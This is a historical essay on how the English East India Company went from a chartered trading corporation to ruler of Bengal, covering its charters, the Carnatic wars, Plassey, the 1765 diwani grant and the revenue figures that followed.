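# The East India Company's conquest of India as a precedent for corporate takeover

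## What was the East India Company, and what was India like around 1750?

The East India Company was an English trading corporation that existed from 1600 to 1874. For its first century and a half it bought pepper, cloth and saltpetre in Asia and sold them in Europe. Between the 1750s and the 1850s it also came to rule most of the Indian subcontinent, with its own army, courts, coins and tax collectors, while still paying dividends to its shareholders. The British Crown took over its remaining powers in 1858, after a rebellion that began in the Company's army. The historian William Dalrymple calls the Company "history's most ominous warning about the potential for the abuse of corporate power" in his popular account *The Anarchy* (2019).

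### The charter and the shareholders

In September 1599 a group of 101 London merchants, unwilling to leave the sea trade with Asia to the Dutch, pledged £30,133 for voyages of their own. Elizabeth I was negotiating peace with Spain and did not want to give offence, so she did not grant their charter until 31 December 1600. According to *The Government of India* (1922), by the parliamentary lawyer Ilbert, the charter turned the Earl of Cumberland and 215 other people into one legal body, whose members elected a governor and 24 managers each year. It gave that body the sole English right to trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, an area that included the whole of the Indian and Pacific oceans, for a renewable term of fifteen years. Any other English merchant who went there risked prison and the loss of ship and cargo.

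Ilbert thought the Company's monopoly was reasonable for its time. European treaties did not apply in the Indian Ocean, so commercial rivals there fought one another, and a single merchant was too weak to bargain with Asian princes or drive off the Dutch. In his view, no European state could support more than one association strong enough to do both.

At first, each member invested in a particular voyage and took a share of its profits. After 1612 the members pooled their money in a joint stock, and in 1657 a charter from Oliver Cromwell merged the several existing stocks into one. Gialdroni (2020), a legal historian, writes that each member had one vote until that year, when votes began to depend on how much a member had invested. The change in capital probably mattered more than the change in voting, because a lasting fund could pay for warehouses and forts that investors in a single voyage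 had no reason to build.

By the mid-eighteenth century, anyone who held £500 of Company stock could vote in the General Court, the shareholders' assembly. *The 'Little Parliament'* (Bowen, 1991) describes this assembly as the ultimate sovereign body within the Company and reports 2,826 stock accounts in March 1773. Every year the voters chose 24 directors, each with at least £2,000 of stock, who sat as the Court of Directors and ran the business through ten committees. One committee dealt with private trade, which employees did on their own account, and another dealt with preventing it. Until 1784 the shareholders could reverse the directors' decisions, and *Government of the East India Company* (2021) records long and bitter deadlocks when they did.

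The Company had to keep lending the government money to retain its monopoly. In 1694 the House of Commons resolved that only an Act of Parliament could bar English subjects from the eastern trade, and in 1698 Parliament gave the monopoly to a rival company in return for a £2 million loan to the government. The old Company bought £315,000 of its rival's stock, and the two merged in stages between 1702 and 1709. Further loans secured extensions of the monopoly: £1.2 million without interest in 1707, £200,000 in 1730, and more than £1 million at 3 per cent in 1744. These loans made the Company a large creditor of the British state, and Marshall (1996), in *The Origins of British Empire in India*, argues that the Company's collapse would have damaged the government's ability to borrow. In 1756 the directors reminded a minister that duties on Asian goods brought the government four times what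 the shareholders received in dividends.

### Forts, courts and the power to make war

The terms of the Company's founding charter that Ilbert sets out include no authority to wage war. The commentary on an online extract, *Charter of the East India Company*, treats this as a clear disadvantage against the Dutch company, which had explicit war powers. The Lowy Institute review of Dalrymple's book, however, dates the Company's authority to "wage war" to the founding charter.

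The Company gained its powers from the Crown later, in stages. In 1661 Charles II allowed it to build forts, send out warships and soldiers, judge everyone living under its governors by English law, and make war or peace with any non-Christian people in the places where it traded. In 1669 he gave it Bombay, which Portugal had ceded to him as part of his wife's dowry, for a rent of £10 a year. A charter of 1677 let the Company mint rupees there. Another, in 1683, let it raise troops and govern them by martial law, though the king kept the right to overrule it on peace and war. By 1758, with fighting under way in India, George II had also allowed it to keep plunder taken by its own forces and to give up conquered Indian territory by treaty.

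The Company's trading stations were called factories after the "factors", or agents, who worked in them. They came under three main settlements, the Presidencies of Madras on the south-east coast, Bombay on the west coast and Calcutta in Bengal. Each Presidency had a governor and a council, usually of twelve to sixteen senior merchants, who decided everything by majority vote. No Presidency had authority over another, and their only common superior was in London, about half a year away by sea. In the early eighteenth century a junior clerk with five years' service earned only £10 a year and a member of council only £80, and both expected to live on private trade. They brought little money from Britain, so they traded largely on loans from Indian merchants, which tied the two groups together.

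There were very few British people in India. Dalrymple says there were never more than 2,000 British traders there in the second half of the century, a figure the Lowy Institute review repeats. Before the 1740s the Company kept garrisons of a few hundred soldiers at Madras, Bombay and Calcutta, and the National Army Museum describes its earliest forces as a handful of guards at its trading posts. The Company's settlements were large, but their people were overwhelmingly Indian. Europeans in the 1750s put the population of Calcutta above 100,000. Marshall thinks such estimates are much too high, but he does not doubt that huge numbers of Indian merchants, artisans and labourers had moved there. This was awkward for the ruler of Bengal, because although trade with Europeans enriched his subjects, a growing part of the wealth lay inside a foreign enclave where he could not reach it.

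### How the Mughal empire raised its taxes

The Mughals, a Muslim dynasty from Central Asia, had ruled in northern India since 1526 and by 1700 claimed nearly the whole subcontinent. A land tax funded their state. Cultivators paid part of the value of their crop to a zamindar, a local landholder who kept a share and passed the rest to the state. *The Company-State* (Stern 2011) notes that zamindars also had judicial and police duties, so for most villagers the tax collector and the local authority were the same person. The emperor often assigned a district's revenue to a nobleman, who in return maintained cavalry for the imperial army. This assignment was called a jagir.

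In each province the emperor split authority between two officers. The governor, or nawab, held the nizamat (command of the troops and criminal justice), and the diwan held the diwani (tax collection and the civil courts). Both answered to the emperor, so the nawab did not control the money that paid his troops. In 1765 the Company obtained the diwani of Bengal and left criminal justice to a nawab who depended on the Company.

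Well before then the Company had a small place in this system, holding zamindari rights over Calcutta and the neighbouring towns of Sutanuti and Govindpur. It had lost a war against the Mughals in 1686–90, and in 1715 it sought their favour with gifts instead. Stern describes how John Surman, an employee from the Patna factory, travelled to Delhi with 160 wagons, 1,200 porters and a clockmaker to maintain the many clocks among the gifts. Surman asked the emperor Farrukhsiyar for free passage for the Company's goods, permanent possession of the three towns and the right to mint coins, among other things. The grant came in 1717, after nearly two years, and the directors gave Surman a bonus of £5,000. British private traders in Bengal also claimed exemption from the nawab's customs duties and quarrelled with his officials about it for decades.

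### The states that followed the Mughals

The emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707 after a quarter of a century of war in the south. His descendants fought over the throne, and provincial governors gradually stopped sending their revenue to Delhi. In Bengal, Murshid Quli Khan, whom Aurangzeb had sent as diwan, became governor as well, and the old separation of tax from troops disappeared there. A Persian army sacked Delhi in 1739. The emperor kept his title and his prestige, and regional rulers went on using Mughal forms, but by 1750 power lay with them:

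- Bengal, together with Bihar and Orissa, had a nawab whose finances were in the hands of a banking house, the Jagat Seths.
- Awadh, in the middle Ganges valley, had a nawab who was also wazir, the emperor's chief minister.
- Hyderabad, in the Deccan plateau, belonged to the Nizam, who ranked near the top of the Mughal hierarchy and behaved as an independent king.
- Arcot, also called the Carnatic, covered the country behind Madras, under a nawab who was in theory the Nizam's subordinate.
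- Mysore, in the southern interior, was still a modest Hindu kingdom. Its general Haidar Ali seized power in 1761 and built an army that more than once beat the Company's.
- The Marathas, a Hindu power that had grown up fighting the Mughals, held much of western and central India under a chief minister, the Peshwa, and half-independent commanders such as Sindhia and Holkar.

Historians disagree about how well these states worked. The old account, which suited the British, was that the Mughal collapse left anarchy and the Company had to impose order. Marshall sets out a newer reading in which the successor states were effective and fairly stable. They replaced grants of revenue to noblemen with tax farming, in which contractors collected the revenue and delivered cash to the ruler. Bankers lent against that cash in advance. The rulers also hired soldiers directly instead of depending on noblemen's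 retinues. On this view, the British took over strong institutions and would have found little worth taking in a real anarchy.

Many Indian historians reject the benign part of this picture because it makes British rule look like a continuation of what came before and a partnership with local elites. They see it as an armed intrusion that wrecked a working economy. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy objects for a different reason. According to a review in Open magazine, he argues that India was already poorer than Britain by the end of the seventeenth century, and that average real income fell between 1600 and 1750. Marshall called the debate indecisive because each side draws its evidence from different regions, and there may be no single answer to the general question of prosperity. The narrower point about institutions seems safer, at least for Bengal, where the Company kept collecting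 revenue through the nawabs' contractors and zamindars, and borrowing from Indian bankers, for years after it took control.

### The Carnatic wars

The French were the first Europeans in this period to use soldiers to gain a claim on Indian taxes. In the 1740s the French company, based at Pondicherry, down the coast from Madras, began to collect revenue on a small scale for the nawabs of Arcot. Britain and France went to war in Europe in 1744, and the fighting reached southern India in 1746, when the French captured Madras. In 1747 the East India Company's directors appealed to the British government for warships, and ministers sent both ships and royal troops. A peace treaty returned Madras in 1748, but by then both companies had larger forces than they needed to guard warehouses. That year the Company also copied the French by raising its first small body of sepoys, Indian infantrymen with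 European drill and weapons, at Madras.

Then rival claimants disputed the thrones of Hyderabad and Arcot. From 1749 the French governor, Joseph-François Dupleix, lent his own candidates troops under French officers, first in Arcot and then in Hyderabad, and received very large grants of revenue in return. The British backed a different claimant to Arcot, Muhammad Ali, on similar terms.

A claimant in this position needed infantry immediately and had little cash, but he could promise the future taxes of a district. A company that accepted could pay its troops from those taxes instead of its trading capital. It also had a reason to keep its client in power, since a rival who took the throne might cancel the grant. Muhammad Ali, who owed his throne to the Company, also relied on heavy borrowing from individual Company employees at Madras to stay solvent, and they recovered their money from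 his revenues when they could.

The troops were worth the price because, in Marshall's account, a small European-trained force could beat an Indian army many times its size. Both sides had muskets and cannon, but Marshall credits the European-trained forces with also having mobile field guns, reliable supply and drilled infantry who fired steady volleys. Indian rulers began to copy these methods within a few years, so the advantage did not last long.

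The fighting went on with few breaks until 1761, when the French lost Pondicherry. Muhammad Ali kept his title and used British troops to subdue his neighbours, but the Company controlled him tightly. A force from Madras under Robert Clive had already gone north and overthrown the Nawab of Bengal in 1757.

### A trader or a government?

Historians long treated 1757 as the year the East India Company stopped being mainly a trading company. Ilbert dated the change to the grant of 1765 and held that until then the Company's people were "primarily traders". Contemporaries found the result bizarre. Adam Smith called a company that was also a sovereign a "strange absurdity", and the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay told Parliament in 1833 that nobody would have guessed from the Company's constitution that it was fit to govern an empire.

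Stern argues that the Company was a kind of government from the seventeenth century onwards, so there was no transformation into one to explain. He thinks it looks like a strange hybrid only to people who assume that governing is the business of nation-states. In early modern England, towns, guilds, universities and colonial proprietors all governed people under charters, and the Company did the same overseas. It taxed, coined money, held courts, executed people on St Helena and conducted a foreign policy that did not always match the Crown's. Peers (2012), in an enthusiastic review, picks out some smaller examples from Stern's book. In 1687 the Company gave Madras a mayor and twelve aldermen, and its officials there ruled on who could carry an umbrella. Raianu (2025) calls the book a landmark study.

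Stern seems to be right about the Company's legal character and habits. Even Ilbert, whose dates imply the opposite, remarked that the Bombay charter of 1669 made the passage from trading association to territorial sovereign "very apparent", and by 1689 the directors were ranking revenue with trade. But the places the Company governed then were islands, forts and port towns. By Marshall's figures, the settlement of 1765 gave it some 20 million subjects and access to a revenue of about £3 million a year, an enormous jump even for a body with long practice in governing. Stern's account helps explain why a board of merchants had the legal powers and experience to rule a province once it held one, but is less helpful in explaining how it came to hold one.

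### Territory and rule, 1600 to 1874

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1600 | Elizabeth I grants the first charter |
| 1639–1690 | The Company settles at Madras (1639), receives Bombay from the Crown (1669) and settles at Calcutta (1690) |
| 1661 | Charles II grants powers to fortify and to make war |
| 1709 | The old and new companies complete their merger |
| 1746–1761 | Wars with the French leave Arcot a client state |
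| 1757 | Victory at Plassey makes Bengal a client state |
| 1765 | The Mughal emperor grants the diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa |
| 1773 | Parliament's Regulating Act creates a governor-general in Bengal |
| 1784 | Parliament sets up a Board of Control over the directors |
| 1799–1803 | The Company defeats Mysore (1799), annexes the Carnatic and part of Awadh (1801) and takes Delhi (1803) |
| 1813 | The Company loses its monopoly of trade with India |
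| 1818 | The Company completes its defeat of the Marathas |
| 1833 | Parliament ends the Company's trading altogether |
| 1843–1856 | The Company annexes Sind (1843), the Punjab (1849) and the rest of Awadh (1856) |
| 1858 | The Crown takes over the government of India after the rebellion of 1857 |
| 1874 | The Company ceases to exist |

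## How did the Company win Bengal at Plassey?

The Company won Bengal by making a bargain with part of the nawab's court. It completed the bargain at the Battle of Plassey on 23 June 1757, where it lost about twenty men. The crisis had begun in April 1756, when the nawab Alivardi Khan died and left the province to his grandson Siraj ud-Daula, who was about 23.

### The loss of Calcutta

Siraj had two main complaints. The first was that Company servants were abusing dastaks, the passes the Company used to claim its customs exemption under the grant of 1717. They also gave these passes to Indian merchants, so the nawab lost duty on trade that wasn't the Company's. The second was that the British, expecting another war with France, were strengthening Calcutta's forts without permission. Alivardi had known that European troops had installed and removed rulers in the south, and had tried to prevent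 this in Bengal.

Siraj told both the British and the French to stop building and to pull down any new works. According to *Bengal in 1756-57* (Hill, 1905), a collection of documents with a narrative introduction, the French got out of this by bribing the nawab's messengers to report well of them. They had also just finished their last bastion, so they could promise to build no more. The British refused. Siraj seized their factory at Cossimbazar, beside his capital Murshidabad, and marched on Calcutta with a very large army. The fort surrendered on 20 June 1756, a day after the governor, Roger Drake, had escaped by ship. That night the nawab's guards locked their prisoners in a small cell, the "Black Hole", where many suffocated. Siraj seems not to have known about the conditions. Survivors reported that 123 of the 146 prisoners died, a figure later historians have generally thought too high.

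Siraj then left the British refugees alone at Fulta, further down the river, where many died of fever. Jean Law, the French chief at Cossimbazar, wrote that Siraj thought a pair of slippers was enough to govern Europeans, and that all Europe held only ten or twelve thousand men. In October Siraj's army killed his cousin Shaukat Jang, who had obtained a rival appointment as nawab from Delhi. Law thought this victory harmed Siraj because it removed his only Indian challenger, so people who wanted a new nawab could now turn only to the English.

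### What Madras told Clive to do

Robert Clive's instructions went well beyond restoring the Company's trade, although a popular version of the story has him taking a kingdom on his own initiative. On 13 October 1756, Hill records, the council at Madras wrote to Bengal that it wanted reparation and full recognition of the Company's privileges as well as the return of its settlements. It said the British should accept a satisfactory peace if the nawab offered one and should not fight for revenge, but that "the sword should go hand-in-hand with the pen" and hostilities should begin as soon as the force arrived. The council also saw great advantage in joining with anyone in Bengal who resented the nawab's government or had "pretensions to the Nabobship". A month later, when it learned of war with France, it asked the naval commander, Admiral Charles Watson, to take the French settlement of Chandernagore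 if he could.

Clive's superiors at Madras had therefore considered backing a rival nawab eight months before Plassey, though as a means of winning the war, not as its purpose. The directors in London had no part in this. They had ordered small committees in Bengal and Madras to manage war and diplomacy, but that was in February 1756, before the crisis began. Madras also gave Clive independent command in military matters, which the refugee council at Fulta resented. He did go against Madras by staying so long. The Madras council had stripped its own garrisons to send him and wanted the troops back to face the French. Before the expedition sailed, Clive had told his father that it might enable him "to do great things".

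### From Calcutta to Chandernagore

The fleet left on 16 October and took two months to arrive. Two ships carrying some 250 Europeans, 430 sepoys and most of the artillery turned back. The British still retook Calcutta on 2 January 1757, after Watson's guns drove out the garrison in a few minutes. They then stormed and plundered the nawab's port of Hugli.

Siraj came back with an army that one British officer put at 100,000 men. At dawn on 5 February, Clive marched nearly 2,000 soldiers and sailors through its camp in thick fog. He had 67 men killed, more than three times as many as he later lost at Plassey. Siraj had about 1,300 men killed or wounded and agreed to peace four days later. He confirmed the Company's privileges, promised to restore its factories and pay for plundered goods, and allowed it to fortify Calcutta and mint coins there. The Select Committee, the small group that now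 managed war and diplomacy at Calcutta, regretted these terms almost at once. It asked Clive to consult his officers about forcing better ones, and they advised against it.

Siraj had also written privately that he would have the same friends and enemies as the British. The British took this as permission to attack the French, which he had certainly not meant to give, but Watson refused to attack without clear consent. Reports of an army coming from Delhi had frightened Siraj, and he offered Clive a lakh of rupees a month (100,000 rupees, then worth £12,500) to help him against it. On 10 March a letter under Siraj's seal told Watson to spare an enemy who sincerely asked for protection but otherwise to do as he thought right. William Watts, the Company's agent at Murshidabad, was paying the secretary who wrote it. Law insisted that Siraj had never ordered it.

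Watson took it as permission. Clive began the siege of Chandernagore on 14 March, and on the 23rd the ships wrecked the fort in a morning. When the news reached London, the Company's stock rose 12 per cent. The defeat left the nawab without a second European power in Bengal to balance against the British. Law still had about a hundred Europeans, but in April Siraj gave in to British pressure and sent them away towards Patna. He also kept writing to Bussy, the French commander in the Deccan, for help that never came.

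### The conspirators

The Jagat Seths, the nawab's bankers, had done more than anyone to put Alivardi on the throne. Siraj treated them as common traders and, by one report, slapped the head of the house in open court. They feared that he would sooner or later plunder them. They had also lent the French about £70,000, so once the British had beaten the French, the bankers needed British goodwill to limit their losses. They worked on both sides through agents. According to Law, they encouraged the British to make extravagant demands and then urged the nawab to refuse them.

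Their first candidate was Yar Lutf Khan, an officer who drew a monthly allowance from them. They soon preferred Mir Jafar, who was related to Siraj by marriage. He was the army's bakhshi, or paymaster, and had much more standing among the soldiers. Hill thinks Mir Jafar finally lost patience when Siraj's favourite minister, Mohan Lal, demanded that all the great men of the court salute him. Mir Jafar could gain the throne, but he risked being killed. In June Siraj dismissed him and sent men to arrest him, but Mir Jafar's followers drove them off.

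Mir Jafar would not commit himself without Rai Durlabh, the treasurer, who commanded a large part of the army. Rai Durlabh had run from Clive in February and was terrified of fighting him again. He hesitated for two days before agreeing, perhaps after Mir Jafar promised him 5 per cent of the spoils.

Omichund was a rich Calcutta merchant who had lost property in the sack of the city and had gone to court as Watts's adviser. He bribed officials and carried messages for the British, and he had backed Yar Lutf Khan for nawab. The choice of Mir Jafar instead left him without influence over the next nawab. He now demanded 5 per cent of Siraj's treasure and, by Clive's later account, another 30 lakhs, and threatened to reveal the plot if he was not paid. The Seths and Mir Jafar wanted nothing to do with him.

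To deceive Omichund, Clive drew up two treaties. The false one, on red paper, gave Omichund 20 lakhs, and the real one gave him nothing. A copy of the real treaty in the British Library lacks the article promising him money. Watson refused to sign the false version, so Clive had another man forge Watson's signature. Clive also told Watts to flatter Omichund, and he haggled over the sum because agreeing quickly might look suspicious. Years later he told a parliamentary committee that he would do it again "a hundred times". Hill says in Clive's defence that nobody on the British side pocketed the money, but he doubts that the trick was necessary, because the other conspirators would probably have accepted whatever terms the British set.

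The members of the Calcutta committee had lost most of what they owned when the city fell and were determined to recover it. They also had a strategic reason to act, since Siraj's letters to Bussy suggested that he would break the peace as soon as French troops arrived. If the plot failed, their small army would be far from its ships and facing a vengeful nawab with a much larger one. Watts, whom Siraj had already threatened to impale, was in the most danger. On 12 June he escaped from Murshidabad by pretending to go hunting.

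### The secret treaty

Early in June Watts had himself carried to Mir Jafar's palace at night in a covered chair of the kind that women used, and Mir Jafar signed. These were the sums he promised, including two that Watts negotiated outside the treaty itself:

| Recipient | Lakhs of rupees | Sterling at the rate of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The Company, for the loss of Calcutta and the cost of the war | 100 | £1,250,000 |
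| European inhabitants of Calcutta | 50 | £625,000 |
| Hindu inhabitants | 20 | £250,000 |
| Armenian inhabitants | 7 | £87,500 |
| Army and navy (outside the treaty) | 40 | £500,000 |
| Select Committee (outside the treaty) | 12 | £150,000 |
| Total | 229 | £2,862,500 |

The total was close to a year of the revenue the Company gained access to in 1765, and Clive and others received large presents on top of it. Mir Jafar also confirmed everything Siraj had granted. He made an offensive and defensive alliance with the British, handed over all the French and their factories, and agreed to build no forts on the river below Hugli. The Company received the land around Calcutta up to 600 yards beyond its defensive ditch, and zamindari rights over a tract to the south. Mir Jafar was to carry all this out within thirty days of becoming nawab.

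### The battle

Clive set out on 13 June with about 900 Europeans and men of mixed descent, 2,100 Indian sepoys and eight small cannon. He had never met Mir Jafar, and the messages that reached him on the march were so vague that on 21 June he called a council of war, by his own account the only one he ever held. He asked his officers whether to attack at once or to dig in until the rains ended and look for other allies. Clive and twelve others voted to wait. Seven, led by Major Eyre Coote, wanted to fight, partly because Law was on his way back to the nawab. An hour later Clive changed his mind. He crossed the river the next day, and a letter from Mir Jafar promising help reached him that same day.

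Siraj had meanwhile weakened himself. To prove British loyalty, Clive had forwarded him a letter in which the Marathas offered to join the British in attacking Bengal. This reassured the nawab so much that he dismissed half his army, and the men who stayed had not received their full pay. He knew that Mir Jafar was plotting against him but did not dare try to arrest him a second time. Instead, he visited Mir Jafar and accepted his oath of loyalty.

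Clive, in *The Battle of Plassey*, his report to the Company a month later, put the nawab's army at 15,000 cavalry and 35,000 infantry, with more than forty cannon. Coote estimated 60,000 men. A Dutch account puts the force that attacked, under Mohan Lal, Mir Madan and others, at about 15,000. Mir Jafar, Rai Durlabh and Yar Lutf Khan commanded the rest, and none of them fought. Clive's total and the Dutch figure together imply that roughly 35,000 men, or 70% of the army, stood aside. That proportion is only approximate, but the loyal troops were clearly a minority.

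The British spent the morning behind the banks of a mango grove while the nawab's guns fired at them with little effect. Clive planned to attack the nawab's camp at night. Around two o'clock, after a cannon shot had killed Mir Madan, the nawab's men began to pull back, and Major Killpatrick advanced from the grove without orders. Clive reprimanded him but decided it was too late to retreat. Towards evening his troops stormed the edge of the camp, and Siraj fled on a camel. Mir Jafar's division had stayed near the British right all day without signalling, and the British fired on it to keep it at a distance.

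Clive reported 22 of his men killed and 50 wounded, most of them Indian. Hill counts slightly fewer dead. The nawab's army lost about 500. Law thought little of the victory as a military feat, since most of Siraj's army was against him and nobody in it knew whom to trust. Hill agrees that the fighting hardly compared with the fighting in February, but he credits Clive with nerve for trusting a stranger's word and advancing.

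### Who began the plot?

Clive told the directors that some of the nawab's principal officers "made overtures to us". He had an obvious reason to say this, since it made the Company look less like the aggressor. An older British view gave him a more active part. The Spectator, reviewing Hill's volumes in 1906, wrote that Clive "managed to detach Mir Jafar from his allegiance". Some later historians have argued that a crisis inside Bengal drew the British in, without any calculated plotting on their part.

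In his 1998 paper *The Road to Plassey*, excerpted in The Daily Star in 2020, the historian Sushil Chaudhury argues from the Company's own records that the British organised the conspiracy and had to keep their Indian partners in it almost until the battle. Watts expected those partners to stay neutral and side with the winner. On 11 June the Calcutta committee decided to march without waiting for a plan from Mir Jafar, because delay might expose the plot. On 19 June, still unsure of Mir Jafar, Clive was considering an alliance with the Marathas or with the emperor's chief minister instead. Siraj had insisted since April that he was keeping the treaty.

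This is good evidence about who drove the plot forward in June, but weaker evidence about where the plot came from. Before Chandernagore fell, Law visited the Seths and gathered from some careless remarks that they already planned to set up another nawab. He warned Siraj, who laughed. The British had been looking for partners for longer. In August 1756 the refugees at Fulta wrote to the Seths and Rai Durlabh, though only to win their goodwill. The advice from Madras about rival claimants came in October, and in January 1757 the British discussed setting up a son of an earlier nawab. On 23 April the committee told Clive to sound out the leading men at court about a revolution, three days before Watts passed on Mir Jafar's offer. The surviving accounts disagree on whether the Seths, Omichund or Yar Lutf Khan made the first proposal that spring.

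It seems most likely that the British and Siraj's courtiers were looking for each other. *The war that defined modern India*, Pillai's review of Chakravarti's recent book on the battle, describes courtiers with several motives at once, including money and personal grudges. Chaudhury is probably right that the plot would have failed without British persistence and troops. But the British did not create the hatred of Siraj at court, and without it they would have had no plausible nawab to put in his place.

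### A nawab in the Company's debt

Mir Jafar came to the British camp the day after the battle, unsure how Clive would receive a man who had helped neither side. He was alarmed when the guard turned out to salute him, and relaxed only when Clive embraced him and greeted him as ruler of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. At Murshidabad a few days later, he held back from the throne until Clive led him to it by the hand, and the courtiers paid homage only after that. His son Miran had Siraj killed soon afterwards.

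Mir Jafar had very little room to act independently. The Company had promised to help him against his enemies only as long as he kept the treaty, which required him to pay nearly £3 million. He also had to pay for any British troops he called for. He could not rely on his own generals, who had just helped overthrow a nawab they disliked, and he had signed away the right to shelter the French, the only other Europeans who might have fought for him. Hill traces his eventual ruin to the long dispute over the treaty payments. In 1760, when much of the money was still owed, the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim.

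## What did the grant of Bengal's taxes in 1765 change?

The grant of 1765 gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes itself. Before then, it had mostly waited for a nawab to pay what he owed. It had already gained some revenue that did not depend on a nawab's promises in 1760, when Mir Qasim gave it the districts of Burdwan, Midnapore and Chittagong in return for the throne.

### The war with Mir Qasim

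Mir Qasim broke with the Company over the customs duties that its servants refused to pay on their private trade. On 25 June 1763 William Ellis, the Company's chief at Patna, attacked the city with about 300 Europeans and 2,500 sepoys. Mir Qasim's troops drove them out and captured him. The Calcutta council put Mir Jafar back on the throne in July. An army under Major Thomas Adams beat Mir Qasim's forces in several hard battles and took Patna in November. Mir Qasim had his British prisoners killed and fled west to Awadh.

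He allied there with Shuja ud-Daula, the Nawab of Awadh, and with the emperor, Shah Alam II, who could not safely enter Delhi and was living under Shuja's protection. Their attack on Patna in May 1764 failed. On 23 October Major Hector Munro met them at Buxar, further up the Ganges, with about 7,000 men, fewer than 900 of them Europeans. Estimates of the opposing army start at around 40,000. The British had about 850 men killed or wounded, nearly twelve times their losses at Plassey.

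Shah Alam, who had taken little part in the battle of Buxar, soon went over to the British. Shuja fought on with Maratha help until the following May. Buxar probably mattered more than Plassey, because it left no army nearby that could challenge the Company in Bengal. It also gave the Company control of Shah Alam, the only man who could legally grant it the province's taxes.

Mir Jafar died early in 1765. In February, his young son Najm ud-Daula signed a treaty with the Calcutta council agreeing to employ no Europeans, so he could not hire officers to train an army like the Company's.

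### What the emperor granted

Clive came back to Bengal as governor in May 1765 and met Shuja and the emperor at Allahabad in August. He returned Awadh to Shuja for 50 lakh (5 million) rupees by a treaty of 16 August. The emperor received the districts of Kora and Allahabad for his upkeep.

*A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds* (Aitchison and Talbot, 1876) prints Shah Alam's grant of 12 August with the accompanying agreements. The emperor made the Company diwan of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, "without the association of any other person", and ordered his descendants to leave it in office "from generation to generation, for ever and ever". The Company had to guarantee him 26 lakhs of rupees a year and pay the expenses of the nawab's government. It could keep the remaining revenue because, the emperor said, it had to maintain a large army to protect the provinces. He did not control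 most of Orissa, which the Marathas had held since the 1740s.

The 26 lakhs came to about £350,000 at the exchange rate Clive used. The Company was to pay it monthly through its factory at Patna, with a reduction if a foreign enemy invaded. Another two lakhs a year went to Najaf Khan, a commander who had joined the British during the war. The terms were fairly good for Shah Alam, since Bengal's rulers had not sent regular revenue to Delhi for years. But he could not make the Company pay, and Hastings stopped the tribute after the emperor moved to Delhi under Maratha protection.

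The nawab accepted a fixed allowance of nearly 54 lakhs. About 18 lakhs were for his household, and the other 36 were for the guards and attendants his dignity required. When new nawabs took the throne in 1766 and 1770, the Company cut the total to 42 lakhs and then to 32 lakhs. In the treaty of 1766, the new nawab also left the defence of the provinces entirely to the Company.

### Why Clive wanted a Mughal office

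The Mughal court had first offered Clive the diwani in the late 1750s. He declined because he did not want to alarm Mir Jafar and had too few troops. By 1765 neither reason applied, and he could probably have declared the Company ruler of Bengal outright, but he had several reasons not to.

The emperor's grant gave the Company a safer claim against the British Crown than conquest would have. In 1757 the Crown's law officers had advised that territory the Company conquered belonged to the king, but that the Company could own land an Indian ruler granted it. The grant also mattered in dealing with other European powers, whose merchants traded in Bengal under Mughal grants too. When Clive left India in 1767, he advised his colleagues to keep up the appearance of the nawab's authority, warning that foreign governments would complain to London if British collectors took over openly. The title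 of diwan was also useful within Bengal, where landholders were used to paying a diwan and the diwan's clerks already had the accounts.

The Company's officials later built a theory of government on this title. The historian Robert Travers argues in *Ideology and Empire* (2007) that men such as Clive and Hastings justified their rule as the restoration of an "ancient constitution" of the Mughal empire. Wilson (2008), reviewing the book, thinks Travers gives too little weight to the conquest that this language helped play down. The settlement of 1765 fits both points, because the emperor's grant was a genuine Mughal document with real legal uses, but he issued it less than a year after his side lost at Buxar.

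### Clive's estimate and the actual revenue

On 30 September 1765 Clive sent the directors an estimate for the coming year. He expected revenue of 250 lakhs of rupees (about £3.4 million), including the districts the Company already held. He subtracted 60 lakhs for civil and military expenses, 42 for the nawab and 26 for the emperor. That left 122 lakhs, or £1,650,900, which he called "clear gain". He expected revenue to rise by 20 or 30 lakhs in later years and said peacetime expenses could never exceed 60 lakhs.

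Clive put the nawab's allowance at 12 lakhs less than the 1765 agreement set. With the agreed sum, Clive's estimate of the surplus would have been 110 lakhs.

Romesh Dutt, an Indian critic of British economic policy, compiled the actual results from a 1773 parliamentary report in his *Economic History of British India* (1902). The years run from May to April, and the sums are in pounds.

| Year | Gross collection | Left after tribute, nawab's allowance and collection costs | Civil and military expenses | Surplus |
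|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1765–66 | 2,258,227 | 1,681,427 | 1,210,360 | 471,067 |
| 1766–67 | 3,805,817 | 2,527,594 | 1,274,093 | 1,253,501 |
| 1767–68 | 3,608,009 | 2,359,005 | 1,487,383 | 871,622 |
| 1768–69 | 3,787,207 | 2,402,191 | 1,573,129 | 829,062 |
| 1769–70 | 3,341,976 | 2,089,368 | 1,752,556 | 336,812 |
| 1770–71 | 3,332,343 | 2,007,176 | 1,732,088 | 275,088 |
| Total | 20,133,579 | 13,066,761 | 9,029,609 | 4,037,152 |

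Clive was about right on revenue. From 1766 to 1769 the Company collected an average of £3.7 million a year, which is what he had forecast once the extra lakhs came in. But he badly underestimated costs. He had forecast 60 lakhs, or about £810,000, and by 1769–70 the Company was spending more than twice that. The surplus was three-quarters of his forecast in the best year and about a sixth in the worst. Meanwhile, the shareholders had voted themselves a higher dividend, and from 1767 the government took £400,000 a year as its share.

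### Government through deputies

At first the Company had Indian deputies collect most of this money under its supervision. It appointed two experienced officials, Muhammad Reza Khan at Murshidabad for Bengal and Shitab Rai at Patna for Bihar. Reza Khan was also the nawab's deputy, a post he had received at the Calcutta council's request. Under the treaty of 1766, he ran the nawab's government with the general Rai Durlabh and the head of the Jagat Seth banking house. Rai Durlabh and the Jagat Seths had taken part in the plot of 1757 and were still in office under a third nawab. The nawab's officers still ran the courts in his name.

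Historians call this arrangement, which lasted until 1772, the dual government. The Company received whatever was left after fixed payments, so it gained from every increase in the tax but did not have to answer to the people who paid it. A cultivator with a complaint had to take it to the nawab's officers, whose superiors owed their jobs to the Company and had to satisfy its demand for revenue. If the complaint was about a British trader or his Indian agent, the nawab's judge had no force to make either of them obey. Dutt writes that Company servants intimidated these judges and used the courts for their own ends.

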